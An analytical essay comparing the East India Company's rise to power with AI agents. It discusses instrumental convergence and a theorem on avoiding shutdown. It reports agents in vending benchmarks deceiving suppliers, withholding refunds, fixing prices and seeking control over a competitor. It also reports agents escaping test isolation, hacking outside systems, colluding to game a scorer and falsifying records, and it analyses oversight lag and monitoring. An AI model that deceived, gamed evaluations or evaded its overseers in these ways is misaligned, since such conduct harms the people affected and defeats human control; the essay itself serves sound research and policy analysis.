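Other companies with similar charters offer another test of the premise. Phillips and Sharman's book *Outsourcing Empire* argues that company-states, more than governments, led Europe's overseas expansion. The company-states it compares turned out very differently.

The Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602, is the closest match. It had a monopoly, a navy and the right to make war, and it took many of Portugal's Asian ports in the first half of the seventeenth century. By the late eighteenth century its governor at Batavia, now Jakarta, ruled more people than lived in the Netherlands. Like the English company, it had trouble with money. For most of the eighteenth century the growing cost of governing its territory exceeded its income from trade, and by 1800 it was bankrupt.

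The Hudson's Bay Company received its charter in 1670 to trade in furs. Its legal powers matched the East India Company's, and it could keep an army and navy, build forts, try criminals and make war on native peoples. It claimed an enormous part of what is now Canada. But it depended almost entirely on Indigenous hunters for its furs, and it had no dense farming population to tax. Blumlo, in *Review of Outsourcing Empire*, attributes its success to isolation and a low profile. It gave up its powers of government in 1870 and continued as an ordinary business for well over a century.

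The Dutch West India Company, chartered in 1621, tried conquest and failed. Starting in 1630, it captured half of Brazil from the Portuguese, but had lost all that territory by the mid-1650s. The war cost more than all the company's profits. New investors refounded it in 1674 as a slave-trading business, and the Dutch state took over its territories when it closed in the 1790s. Companies in the Atlantic were nearer to Europe than those in Asia, so their governments could interfere more easily and their European rivals could reach them sooner.

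Many other companies never came close to becoming rulers. The London Review of Books' *Outsourcing Empire*, a review of the book, points out that in 1600 England already had a company trading with Russia, as well as the Levant Company. Neither conquered anybody. The kings of France, Denmark and Portugal set up companies but would not let investors run them, and most soon failed. In the late nineteenth century European governments chartered companies again in Africa and the Pacific, sometimes copying the old charters word for word. These companies either collapsed within a few years or lingered on at a loss.

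Two of the companies in this comparison came to rule very large populations. Phillips and Sharman chose important companies, so the comparison can't show how often armed trading companies became rulers, but it is enough to reject the idea that armed trade normally leads to empire.

### When a merchant can become a ruler

A commercial agent can gradually become a ruler, but only under certain conditions. The Company and its Dutch counterpart both came to govern millions of people, and the cost of defending the land they taxed helped drive them to expand further. The desire for profit alone did not make either company a ruler.

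The Company's monopoly was one condition for its becoming a ruler. It let the Company recover the cost of forts over decades and gave the merchants a reason to use political power against competitors. Another condition was the right to make war, which the Company got from the Crown long before Plassey rather than gradually through the market. *Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025) points out that today's technology billionaires have no armies like the Company's and work through the state instead. An AI developer's route to political power would therefore have to begin differently.

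A monopoly and the right to make war were not enough to make a company a ruler on the East India Company's scale. The Hudson's Bay Company had both, but its territory had little worth taxing. Bengal had millions of farmers and weavers, and their taxes could pay for an army large enough to take the next province.

Finally, the local states had to be too weak or divided to stop the Company. Its history is the best test of this condition, because its ambitions changed less than its surroundings did. The directors already wanted Indian revenue in 1689, but they got it on a large scale only in 1765, from an emperor whose army their troops had beaten the year before.

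## Do AI agents told to make money seek power?

The Company took over Bengal's revenue once the local powers were too weak to stop it. The drift argument applies to AI only if an agent told to make money would also take such an opportunity, because power would help it make more. Philosophers have argued from general principles about whether it would. Since 2025, researchers have also tested a similar question by putting AI agents in charge of small businesses.

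### What instrumental convergence has to show

The general argument is instrumental convergence: power is useful for almost any goal, so most agents will seek it.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the usual arguments show only that power is useful to agents, not that they will pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he were sure to get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Whether an agent will pursue power therefore depends on what else it values, and whether it will cause a catastrophe also depends on how much power it would pursue and what it would sacrifice to get it.

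He mainly disputes the claim that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity. The drift argument requires only a weaker claim, because an AI agent that came to control the taxes of one province would be fairly comparable to the Company in 1765. But the argument still depends on the agent pursuing power, and power's usefulness is not enough to show that it would.

### A theorem about being switched off

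*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attempt to formalize instrumental convergence mathematically. It describes the world as a Markov decision process, which is a list of possible states, the actions available in each state, and the chance that each action leads to each next state. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time.

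They define the power of a state as the reward an agent could get from there on, averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the total reward from state s under the best policy, and E is the average over goals. R(s) is the reward for being in s at the start, which the formula subtracts because the agent did nothing to earn it. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

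Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent's power then grows with the number of states it can choose to settle in. An agent that has been switched off stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average value of one random number. An agent that can settle in the better of two states has a power of 2/3, the average value of the higher of two random numbers.

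The result about shutdown comes from swapping rewards around. For an agent that cares about its long-run average reward, it goes roughly like this:

1. Take any goal for which being switched off is the best outcome.
2. Swap the reward for being off with the reward of some other state where the agent could stay. Now it does best by staying on.
3. So every goal that favours shutdown has at least one partner that favours staying on. If the agent could settle in several other states, it has more than one.

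Suppose an agent could settle in any of a hundred states, one of which is being switched off, and its goal values only one of them. For ninety-nine of the hundred such goals, the agent should avoid being switched off. This is the sense in which optimal policies "tend to" seek power. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it best not to die immediately, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

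This result is about which goals reward staying on, not which goals developers will give their systems. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to choose good ones. Their proofs cover optimal policies in a finite world where the agent always knows what state it is in. Even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal, and an agent running a shop cannot see whether a supplier is lying. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would accumulate resources at everybody else's expense, which is the claim that most closely resembles the Company's history.

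Turner later extended the theory from optimal policies to learned ones in a chapter of his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). But as *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes, he has also argued that trained systems do not optimise reward, which is a reason for caution about applying any of these results to such systems.

Thorstad has a more basic objection to counting goals. He imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent does nothing but count sheep and can never leave. Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the agent's world, so by the same reasoning most goals would favour going there. That would give us an easy way to retire a dangerous AI, and if this seems absurd, counting goals is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

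We know the goal of an agent told to make money, so we don't have to count goals. It can't make money while switched off, so a pure profit-maximiser has a reason to stay on whether or not the theorem applies to it. Whether it also has a reason to govern people depends on what it would earn and risk by doing so.

### When power is worth the risk

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has tried to set out those costs and benefits. In an essay from his series on solving the alignment problem, he asks when it would be rational for an AI to "go rogue", meaning to seek power in harmful ways that people did not intend. The agent must be able to plan and carry out its plans, and it must know enough about the world to notice a route to power. It must also care about some outcome over a period long enough to gain power and then use it. For example, an agent with ten minutes to finish a piece of code would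 not have time to steal extra computers, even though it might find them useful.

Even an agent like this will seek power only if its best rogue option beats its best honest one. Carlsmith's example is an employee who could steal from her company by hacking its payment system. Her choice depends on how content she is with her job, how much she would gain, how likely she is to succeed, how bad it would be to get caught and how much she dislikes stealing.

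Suppose an employee values her job at 100, a successful theft at 150 and getting caught at −200. Stealing is worthwhile only if her chance of success is above 86 per cent. If she dislikes stealing enough to take 20 off the value of both outcomes, the chance must be above 91 per cent. Either a pay rise or a better security system might keep her honest, even if her character stayed the same.

Carlsmith thinks older arguments about AI risk could skip this comparison because they imagined a superintelligence able to take over the world easily and in many ways. Such a system would be unlikely to fail and could find a route that avoided anything it disliked doing, so even a slight preference for being in charge would be enough. For weaker systems, the outcome depends on the risk of failure, what the system would have to do, and how much it wants to be in charge. He also doubts that most commercial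 tasks last long enough to make trying to take power worthwhile, though helping a company grow over five years might.

The Company's history fits this account well. Between 1689 and 1765, the directors' wish for Indian revenue changed much less than their chance of getting it. The Company's permanent capital also let it wait. An AI agent that has to show a profit by the end of the year is more like one of the Company's servants, who hoped to get rich and go home. The servants could still do harm in a short time, because the Company had already provided the army.

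### Putting AI agents in charge of shops

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company, tests AI agents by giving them businesses to run. In its founders' first paper on the subject, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), language models operated a simulated vending machine. The failures it describes were mostly due to confusion. In one run, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet couldn't stock its machine. It looked for a support team that didn't exist, then announced that it was closing the business. When the daily fees continued, it sent an emergency email to complain about them.

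Agents running real vending machines did little better. For Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs put an agent called Claudius in charge of one at Anthropic's headquarters. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), at first it lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let the staff talk it into steep discounts. In another trial, in a newspaper's offices, one agent ran the kiosk and a second acted as chief executive. Futurism reports that the business began with $1,000 and was ruined by purchases that included a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

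By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines, which had sold over $14,000 worth of goods to more than 500 people. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists power-seeking and deception among the behaviors the company was monitoring for.

In 2026 Andon Labs gave an AI agent named Luna a shop to run. Luna had a corporate credit card, and its only instructions were to spend less than $100,000 and make a profit, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). It advertised for staff and hired two people, but did not tell them up front that an AI would be their only boss, and it failed to schedule anyone for opening day. By September the shop was losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Luna has authority over its staff, but it did not seize that authority. Andon Labs legally employs them, guarantees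 their pay and says it will step in when necessary.

The newest test suggests that many agents are still poor at this kind of work. In *AutoVend* (2026), agents manage a network of vending machines and must pay for every visit to restock one. Four of the five agents did worse than simple stock-control rules.

### Lies, cartels and a dependent competitor

Agents have become much better at running a single vending machine. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers on the internet, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and pays $2 a day for the site. Suppliers may try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. The instructions tell the agent to maximise profits and add that "you will be judged solely on your bank account balance". In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held first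 place, with an average of $15,515 over five runs.

In a second version, the Arena, several agents run competing machines at the same location. They can email and trade with one another, but Andon Labs scores each one separately. Agents have behaved quite badly there, even though their only task was to sell snacks.

The July 2026 contest was between Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a Chinese model, Kimi K3. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), the agents began to coordinate prices once they learned they would be competing. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 broke eleven truces, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that Opus 5 invented competing quotes when negotiating with suppliers,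 and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six runs. It recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed dividing up the products or setting minimum prices.

That last detail is relevant to one of Thorstad's arguments. He asked an older model, GPT-4o, whether it would give everybody tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused for the right moral reasons. He takes this as a sign that language models understand people's wishes too well to do terrible harm in pursuit of a badly worded goal. But an agent can know a rule, say so and break it later. Fixing the price of a soft drink is much less serious than giving people tumours, though, and a model that does the first might well still refuse to do the second.

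Two of the agents also tried to control competitors. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, planned to become a competitor's wholesale supplier so it could dictate his prices. It wrote of "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". In separate business simulations at Andon Labs, it formed price-fixing cartels in nine of twelve runs. The Japanese site TechFeed reports that Opus 5 started wholesaling without being told to, and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

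The table sets the conduct of these models beside their average balances in the single-player test. The conduct comes mostly from the Arena.

| Model | Balance after a year | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Lied to suppliers, promised refunds it did not pay, joined a price cartel |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Lied to suppliers, denied refunds |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | "Clean tactics", according to the head of OpenAI |
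| Claude Opus 4.8 | Outside the top ten | Some price cartels, but no deception or power-seeking found |
| Claude Fable 5 | Outside the top ten | Lied to a supplier, started price collusion, planned to make a competitor dependent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Proposed a minimum price and undercut it, broke two truces |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented quotes, broke eleven truces, tied discounts to competitors' prices |

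All these models had essentially the same task, but they behaved differently. This is evidence against the simple premise that an instruction to make money is enough to produce an agent that seeks control. The developer's training must matter too. Even models from the same developer varied, and the problem did not steadily get better or worse. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found that Opus 4.8 showed none of its predecessors' deception or power-seeking, but both returned with Fable 5.

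It is also unclear whether bad behaviour earns more money. Opus 4.8 behaved better and earned much less, but partly because it fell for fraudulent suppliers, which is a failure of competence rather than a result of honesty. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena without using the same tricks. The claim about tricks comes from Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI and so has an interest in it.

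### How close is this to government?

Lying to suppliers and fixing prices are ordinary commercial misconduct. Human traders have always done both, and most never governed anybody. The Company was a ruler in Bengal because people had to pay it whether or not they had agreed to, and could not take their business elsewhere.

By that standard, no agent in these tests has sought to govern. The plan to make a competitor dependent comes closest, because it was meant to take away his ability to leave. If it had worked, he would still have been free to close his business or look for another wholesaler, but he would have had less say over his own prices. This is some evidence that an agent with a purely commercial goal can treat control over others as a way to earn more, although control over a competitor's prices is far less power than the diwani gave the Company.

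That the agents did nothing worse is only weak evidence that they are safe. The simulation has no police to bribe, no laws to change and nobody to tax, and it ends after a year. In Carlsmith's terms, an agent has no larger gain available and no time to benefit from one. The Company's directors in 1689 would probably also have concentrated on sales if they had only a vending machine to run for twelve months.

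However, the results may exaggerate how badly the agents would behave in a real business. The instructions heavily emphasized money, and a model may treat a simulation as a game. Five days before Andon Labs published its less favorable results, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. According to TechFeed, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs replied that nobody has established that AI models can tell a test from the real world as reliably as people can tell a video game from real life. That seems a fair reason not to dismiss the results, but they come from one company and a small number of runs, so nine cartels out of twelve is not a reliable estimate of the rate in a real market.

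### Would competition stop a conqueror?

Some people who accept that AI agents might want power still doubt that they could get it through business. A delivery firm that spent its profits on a private army would have less to spend on vans, so it would lose customers to firms that only delivered parcels. If it attempted a coup anyway, it would face police forces and armies that specialise in stopping coups, start with far more resources and would have their own AI. Most other firms would side with the government, since they also depend on property rights.

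The Arena lends this a little support. Its agents could not trust each other to hold drink prices and broke fourteen truces in one contest, so they would have trouble conspiring against the state. But those agents were different models competing for separate scores. If most firms used copies of the same model, and those copies shared an aim of their own, thousands of apparent competitors might cooperate easily. Carlsmith has a related worry about relying on powerful AI systems to restrain one another, because people would be in trouble if the systems joined forces or if each separately stopped taking instructions.

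A firm can also gain a great deal of power without attempting a coup, by lobbying for favourable laws, writing contracts that few customers understand and making itself hard to replace. It is not the job of the police to prevent any of this, and a firm that does it well may beat its competitors.

The Company's monopoly protected it from cheaper English firms, so it could spend heavily on forts and soldiers without losing customers at home. Its French and Dutch competitors in Asia made it more warlike. By the 1740s no government in India was strong enough to make European companies compete peacefully, and a company that saved money on soldiers risked losing its ports. So competition prevents conquest only where a state can stop all the competitors from using force.

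AI markets don't currently look much like the Company's monopoly. The ten best models on Vending-Bench 2 come from four developers. Andon Labs estimates that the best Chinese models are about 111 days behind the best Western ones, and would catch up in October 2027 if both trends continued. A vending machine test is weak evidence about market share, and straight-line forecasts often fail. Still, a 111-day lead is tiny compared with the Company's 213-year monopoly on trade with India.

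This could change if one AI developer won the monopoly that Mukunda thinks investors are betting on, because it could then spend money on political power without losing customers. But the Company could also take unlicensed competitors such as Thomas Sandys to court. An AI developer would need a government willing to outlaw its competitors to be as safe from competition as the Company was.

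## How much did slow communication matter, and what is the equivalent for AI?

The Company's directors had limited control over their employees in Asia, partly because mail was slow. A governor in Calcutta could start a war, win it and sign the treaty before anyone in London knew about it. With AI agents, the problem is speed rather than distance. A developer can monitor its agents directly, but they may do a great deal before a person has reviewed any of it.

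Both are problems of oversight lag, the time between an action and when a supervisor learns of it and can respond.

### Letters by sail, steam and cable

Early in the nineteenth century, British residents of India expected a letter to take five or six months to reach England by sailing ship. But Chapman, in *New geography, new economy*, puts the fastest possible journey at 100 days, and The Postal Museum's *Postal History of India* gives three months for the mail. By 1835 Thomas Waghorn was selling a service that carried letters overland through Egypt, between Suez and Alexandria, and got them to England in 35 days.

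| Means | One way | Letter and reply |
|---|---|---|
| Sail, usual | 5 to 6 months | 10 to 12 months |
| Sail, at the fastest | 100 days | 200 days |
| Waghorn's route across Egypt, 1830s | 35 days | 70 days |
| Ship through the Suez Canal, from 1869 | 25 days | 50 days |
| Telegraph in 1870, with the cables working | 1 day | 2 days |

The last column is double the journey time, so it does not include any time to consider a reply. The figures are also for India in general. Calcutta's letters by way of Egypt probably took longer, because the city is on the far side of the country from Bombay.

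Chapman dates the telegraph's arrival in India to 1864, six years after the Company lost the country to the Crown. We therefore can't learn from the Company's history how nearly instant messages would have affected it. The first line was often slow, and telegrams could take months to get through the Ottoman Empire, Germany and France, according to *The British And The Electric Telegraph In India Part 3*.

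Once the cables improved, people caused most of the delay. The Qatar Digital Library's *ABSTRACT OF LETTERS FROM INDIA 1870* contains an exchange about the route of a new cable. London telegraphed on 31 May, and the government of India received the message on 1 June and replied on 7 June. A director of the telegraph company then complained, in a telegram in the same volume, that officials in London knew nothing about the proposal and had found the Viceroy's message only "after some trouble". Broken cables also caused delays. A customer who wanted to telegraph to Calcutta that winter learned that it would take five or six days because of a break between Lisbon and Gibraltar, according to a letter in The Times' *The Post Office and the Telegraphs*.

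### Acting first

The diwani is the most important case of a Company servant acting before the directors in London could approve or object. Clive accepted it on 12 August 1765. The news reached London the following April, and the directors answered in May. Even the fastest ship could not have brought their answer to Calcutta until a full year after the grant.

The Company's directors could still have told Clive to give the taxes back, or replaced him with somebody who would. Instead they asked for more Indian goods. The delay meant they could not prevent the decision, and a year of collecting Bengal's revenue must have made it harder to undo, but the money seems a better explanation of why they did not try to reverse it.

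Slow mail also weakened the orders the directors sent. By the time an order to stay out of a quarrel between two Indian rulers arrived, the news it was based on was a year old. A governor who ignored it might be disobeying for his own reasons, or he might be right that the facts had changed, and the directors would have had trouble telling which.

### Did faster mail restrain the Company?

The Company was still annexing territory in the 1850s, when a letter and its reply took a few months at most. This suggests that slow mail was not a main cause of its conquests, since faster mail should otherwise have reduced them.

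Lord Dalhousie, governor-general from 1848 to 1856, annexed the Punjab in 1849 on his own authority after defeating its Sikh rulers, and London approved afterwards. In 1855 he asked London for permission to annex Awadh, a large kingdom in northern India, and waited for the reply. The directors and the ministers above them told him to go ahead, and he annexed it in February 1856.

Faster mail probably tightened London's control, because a governor-general could now ask London before acting and sometimes did. But London used that control to approve another conquest. Two annexations are too few to settle how much the mail mattered in general, but they suggest that shortening the delay in oversight restrains an agent only when the supervisor and the agent want different things.

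Calcutta faced its own delays in oversight, which faster ships did not reduce. Chapman mentions that Lord Roberts needed three months to ride from Calcutta to Peshawar, near the Afghan border, in 1852, and a regiment needed twice as long. Waghorn's letters had reached England in less than half the time Roberts took.

### How many decisions fit into the lag?

An AI agent's oversight lag is much shorter than a governor's, but so is the time it takes to do something. One way to compare them is to divide the lag by the time one decision takes:

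decisions before a response = oversight lag ÷ time per decision

For a governor in 1760, assume that:

- news takes six months to reach London and the answer takes six months to come back
- the directors answer at once
- he makes one important decision a week, such as moving troops or signing a treaty

For an AI agent, assume that:

- a person reads everything it has done once every 24 hours, and can stop it immediately
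- it works without a break
- it takes one action every ten seconds, such as running a command or sending a message

| | Governor, 1760 | AI agent, reviewed daily |
|---|---|---|
| Longest oversight lag | 365 days | 86,400 seconds |
| Time per decision | 7 days | 10 seconds |
| Decisions before a response | about 52 | 8,640 |

On these assumptions, the agent makes about 166 times as many decisions as the governor before anyone can object. Reviewing it every hour would reduce that to 360 decisions, still about seven times the governor's number.

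The weak point of this comparison is that the two kinds of decision are not equally serious. The Company's governor, Henry Vansittart, made a single decision when he replaced the nawab of Bengal in October 1760, while most of an agent's actions are as minor as opening a file. If one action in 166 mattered as much as one of the governor's weekly decisions, an agent would make as many decisions of that weight between reviews as he did. For most agents today, the true share must be far lower. However, Bengal had only one governor, and a developer may run thousands of agents. Seven hundred of them at this pace would take about six million actions between daily reviews.

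### What logs and off switches change

An AI developer can monitor and stop its agents much faster than the Company's directors could control their governors. Software can record every action an agent takes, and often the reasoning it writes out beforehand. The developer can stop the agent within seconds, whereas the directors could only dismiss a governor by letter. A second program can also check each action before it takes effect, which removes the delay for any action it flags as dangerous.

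If developers used all of this well, the comparison with the Company's slow mail would mostly fail. Two break-ins by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 offer evidence of how well a leading developer used it. Both happened while OpenAI was testing or evaluating models internally, without some of the safeguards in its public products.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents began reaching the internet on 8 July and, between 11 and 13 July, compromised parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

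Hugging Face discovered the attack first. It stopped the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI asked, as an ordinary customer, whether its own data was affected. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring flagged strange activity in its own systems. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how, on 20 July, the company connected this activity to the attack. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that OpenAI's investigators had found, and Hugging Face replied that it had already done so. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

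That makes nine days from the start of the break-in to its discovery, but OpenAI had earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, which staff traced to agents in the same kind of test that were using shared software as an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected software offline and changed some of its controls, then resumed the tests on 7 July. Its report says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand at the time how significant the agents' messages were. For those two weeks the problem was how people judged what they had seen, rather than how fast the news travelled.

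METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the best account of the agents' conduct. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, sent two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. The three investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which were meant to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, or roughly one every six seconds. More than fifty agents joined within hours of the first message, and about 700 eventually took part in the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into passing them on tasks that were often impossible.

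The agents also divided up the work. One sent out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and agents that received assignments often passed parts of them to others. Some risked failing their own task to get information for the group. METR says the group reached milestones that its members could not have reached alone.

The comparison with the Company seems closest here. Clive and his colleagues in Calcutta could agree on a plan over dinner, while a response from London took a year. The agents could likewise consult each other many times before anyone realized they were working together. A reviewer who read one agent's record at a time might also have seen only a small, puzzling part of the plan.

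IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. Over five full days, that is about 3,500 a day, or one every 25 seconds across all the agents. So the ten-second figure above may be too fast for each agent in a large group, or the investigators may have recovered only some of the agents' actions. Somebody reviewing the attack once a day would have been thousands of actions behind.

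### The Medicare portal, June 2026

The second break-in was less dramatic but took much longer to come out. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent saw unpublished totals and internal file names. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

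Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the rest from documents the Australian government released in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. It waited until 10 September to warn Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, and did so by emailing an address meant for public tips. The agency noticed the email almost 36 hours later. It took the portal offline on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the break-in on 19 September. The public learned of it on 24 September, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported.

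| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11 to 13 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI discovers it | 20 July | by 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the organisation | 20 July | 10 September |
| The public learns of it | 16 July, and of OpenAI's part on 21 July | 24 September |
| Break-in to OpenAI's discovery | 9 days | up to 54 days |
| Break-in to OpenAI's warning | 9 days | 83 days |

This warning reached Australia 83 days after the break-in, though an email takes seconds. A fast sailing ship would have taken only a little longer to carry it from India to London. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the break-in and at least 29 more to report it. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand the facts first, and that it should have warned people sooner.

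The case also supports the argument for keeping logs. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the break-in "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. OpenAI could write that email only because it had kept records and later searched them. The East India Company's directors in London could not have replayed a governor's conversations two months later.

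### Why the response still comes late

Complete records are useful only if someone can read them. METR had about 1,300 transcripts from July, each extremely long, and used AI agents for much of the analysis, though it describes them as often unreliable. It found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. In The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. OpenAI told the Australians that it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for other incidents, and that it had notified over a hundred organisations.

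Stopping an agent can be slow too. On 20 September an OpenAI agent that was supposed to have no internet access sent questions to an outside chatbot. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes. The training run should have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff were unsure whether they should stop it. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that they stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. An agent that acts once every ten seconds could take 900 more actions in that time. This agent did little harm, and OpenAI afterwards paused the training of its most capable models.

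Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to describing such events as the work of rogue agents. They want investigators to look at how managers set up the tests and what decisions they made. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, makes a similar argument. It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of trouble for weeks before the July attack, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents, according to IBTimes UK's account of the complaint. No court has tested these claims, but OpenAI's own dates give some support to the objection to blaming rogue agents. People chose to let the run continue on 27 June and to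 wait a month before emailing Australia.

They also point to a second lag, between the developer and everyone else, because the public depends on the developer to discover and disclose what its agents have done. This lag may be getting shorter. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. This had happened only a few weeks earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has also agreed to let four outside groups examine its systems, and that METR will assess how it monitors its largest training run.

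The directors could not speed up letters that travelled by sailing ship, but an AI developer can shorten its oversight lag if it is willing to spend money and interrupt its own work more often. OpenAI already had a program that automatically reviews agents' actions in its products, but had not applied it to the July tests. OpenAI later ran the program on records of the attack and says it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. This is OpenAI's assessment of its own product, made after it knew what to look for. An automatic reviewer is also an AI system, so people would have to check its work at least some of the time.

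## Could an AI rule without the people the Company needed?

The Company's directors in London needed people to govern India for them but could not supervise those people. The men who collected the taxes and led the troops might have aims different from the directors'. Some writers on AI think this kind of dependence limits every ruler, and that AI could remove the limit.

### Who did the work

The thousand or so Europeans in the Company's civil administration were far too few to govern its territory without help. The army depended on Indians just as heavily. The figures for 1845 on The Victorian Web break down like this:

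| Troops in India, 1845 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Company's Indian soldiers | 235,684 | 85% |
| The Company's European soldiers | 13,715 | 5% |
| The Crown's officers and men | 28,112 | 10% |

That is between five and six Indian soldiers for every European, about the same proportion as on the Madras coast in 1767. British officers commanded the regiments, but Indian officers called subedars and jemadars ranked between them and the men. David shows that many of these Indian officers led the mutiny in 1857.

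A ruler can try to replace the people it doesn't trust, but the replacements may be expensive. After the rebellion, a commission recommended keeping at least 80,000 European troops in India, with only two Indian soldiers for each. According to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, the MP Henry Baillie objected in July 1859 that 80,000 Europeans in India would cost as much as 160,000 in England, and he doubted that Britain could find them. The army was already 10,000 men short, though it had lowered its height requirement as far as it could and was giving recruits free kit.

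### Private trade

The Company's employees also traded for themselves. Around 1680 the Company stopped shipping goods between Asian ports and left this "country trade" to individuals. It let its ships' officers fill part of the hold with their own goods. Many captains went far beyond this allowance, sailing from port to port on their own business while the Company in London waited for its cargo.

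Ship captains posed another principal-agent problem for the directors. The directors wanted ships home quickly, but captains earned more by staying in Asia. The directors got most of their information about a voyage from the people who had been on it, and even when they heard about misconduct, years could pass before they punished anyone.

*Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade* (Erikson and Bearman, 2006) reconstructs the routes of 4,572 voyages between 1601 and 1833 to find out how private trade affected the Company. The most obvious harm was that ships ran late. The Company leased its ships and had to pay the owners a fee for every delay, and these fees may have been as much as 36 per cent of a season's profits.

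The benefit was a better trading network. Asian trade in 1680 consisted of regional markets with few links between them, and captains looking for a profit sailed from one to another. In the 1720 season, for example, the Prince Augustus traded between Arabia and western India, while the Lyell went to Batavia and China. The Princess Amelia connected these two routes by calling at eight ports, from Mokha in Arabia to Amoy in China. As such links multiplied, the Company learned more about prices and had other suppliers to turn to when one failed.

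The Dutch company did not let its employees join the country trade, and ran its business in Asia through a single headquarters at Batavia. It failed to open a direct trade with China, and Erikson and Bearman believe that its tighter control hurt it more in the long run than private trade hurt the English. The English directors had not planned to gain from private trade. Their letters kept demanding "quick despatch", and they offered captains bonuses for punctuality. The network's value is also hard to judge, because the Dutch company was losing money on its territories in the same period and might have fallen behind anyway.

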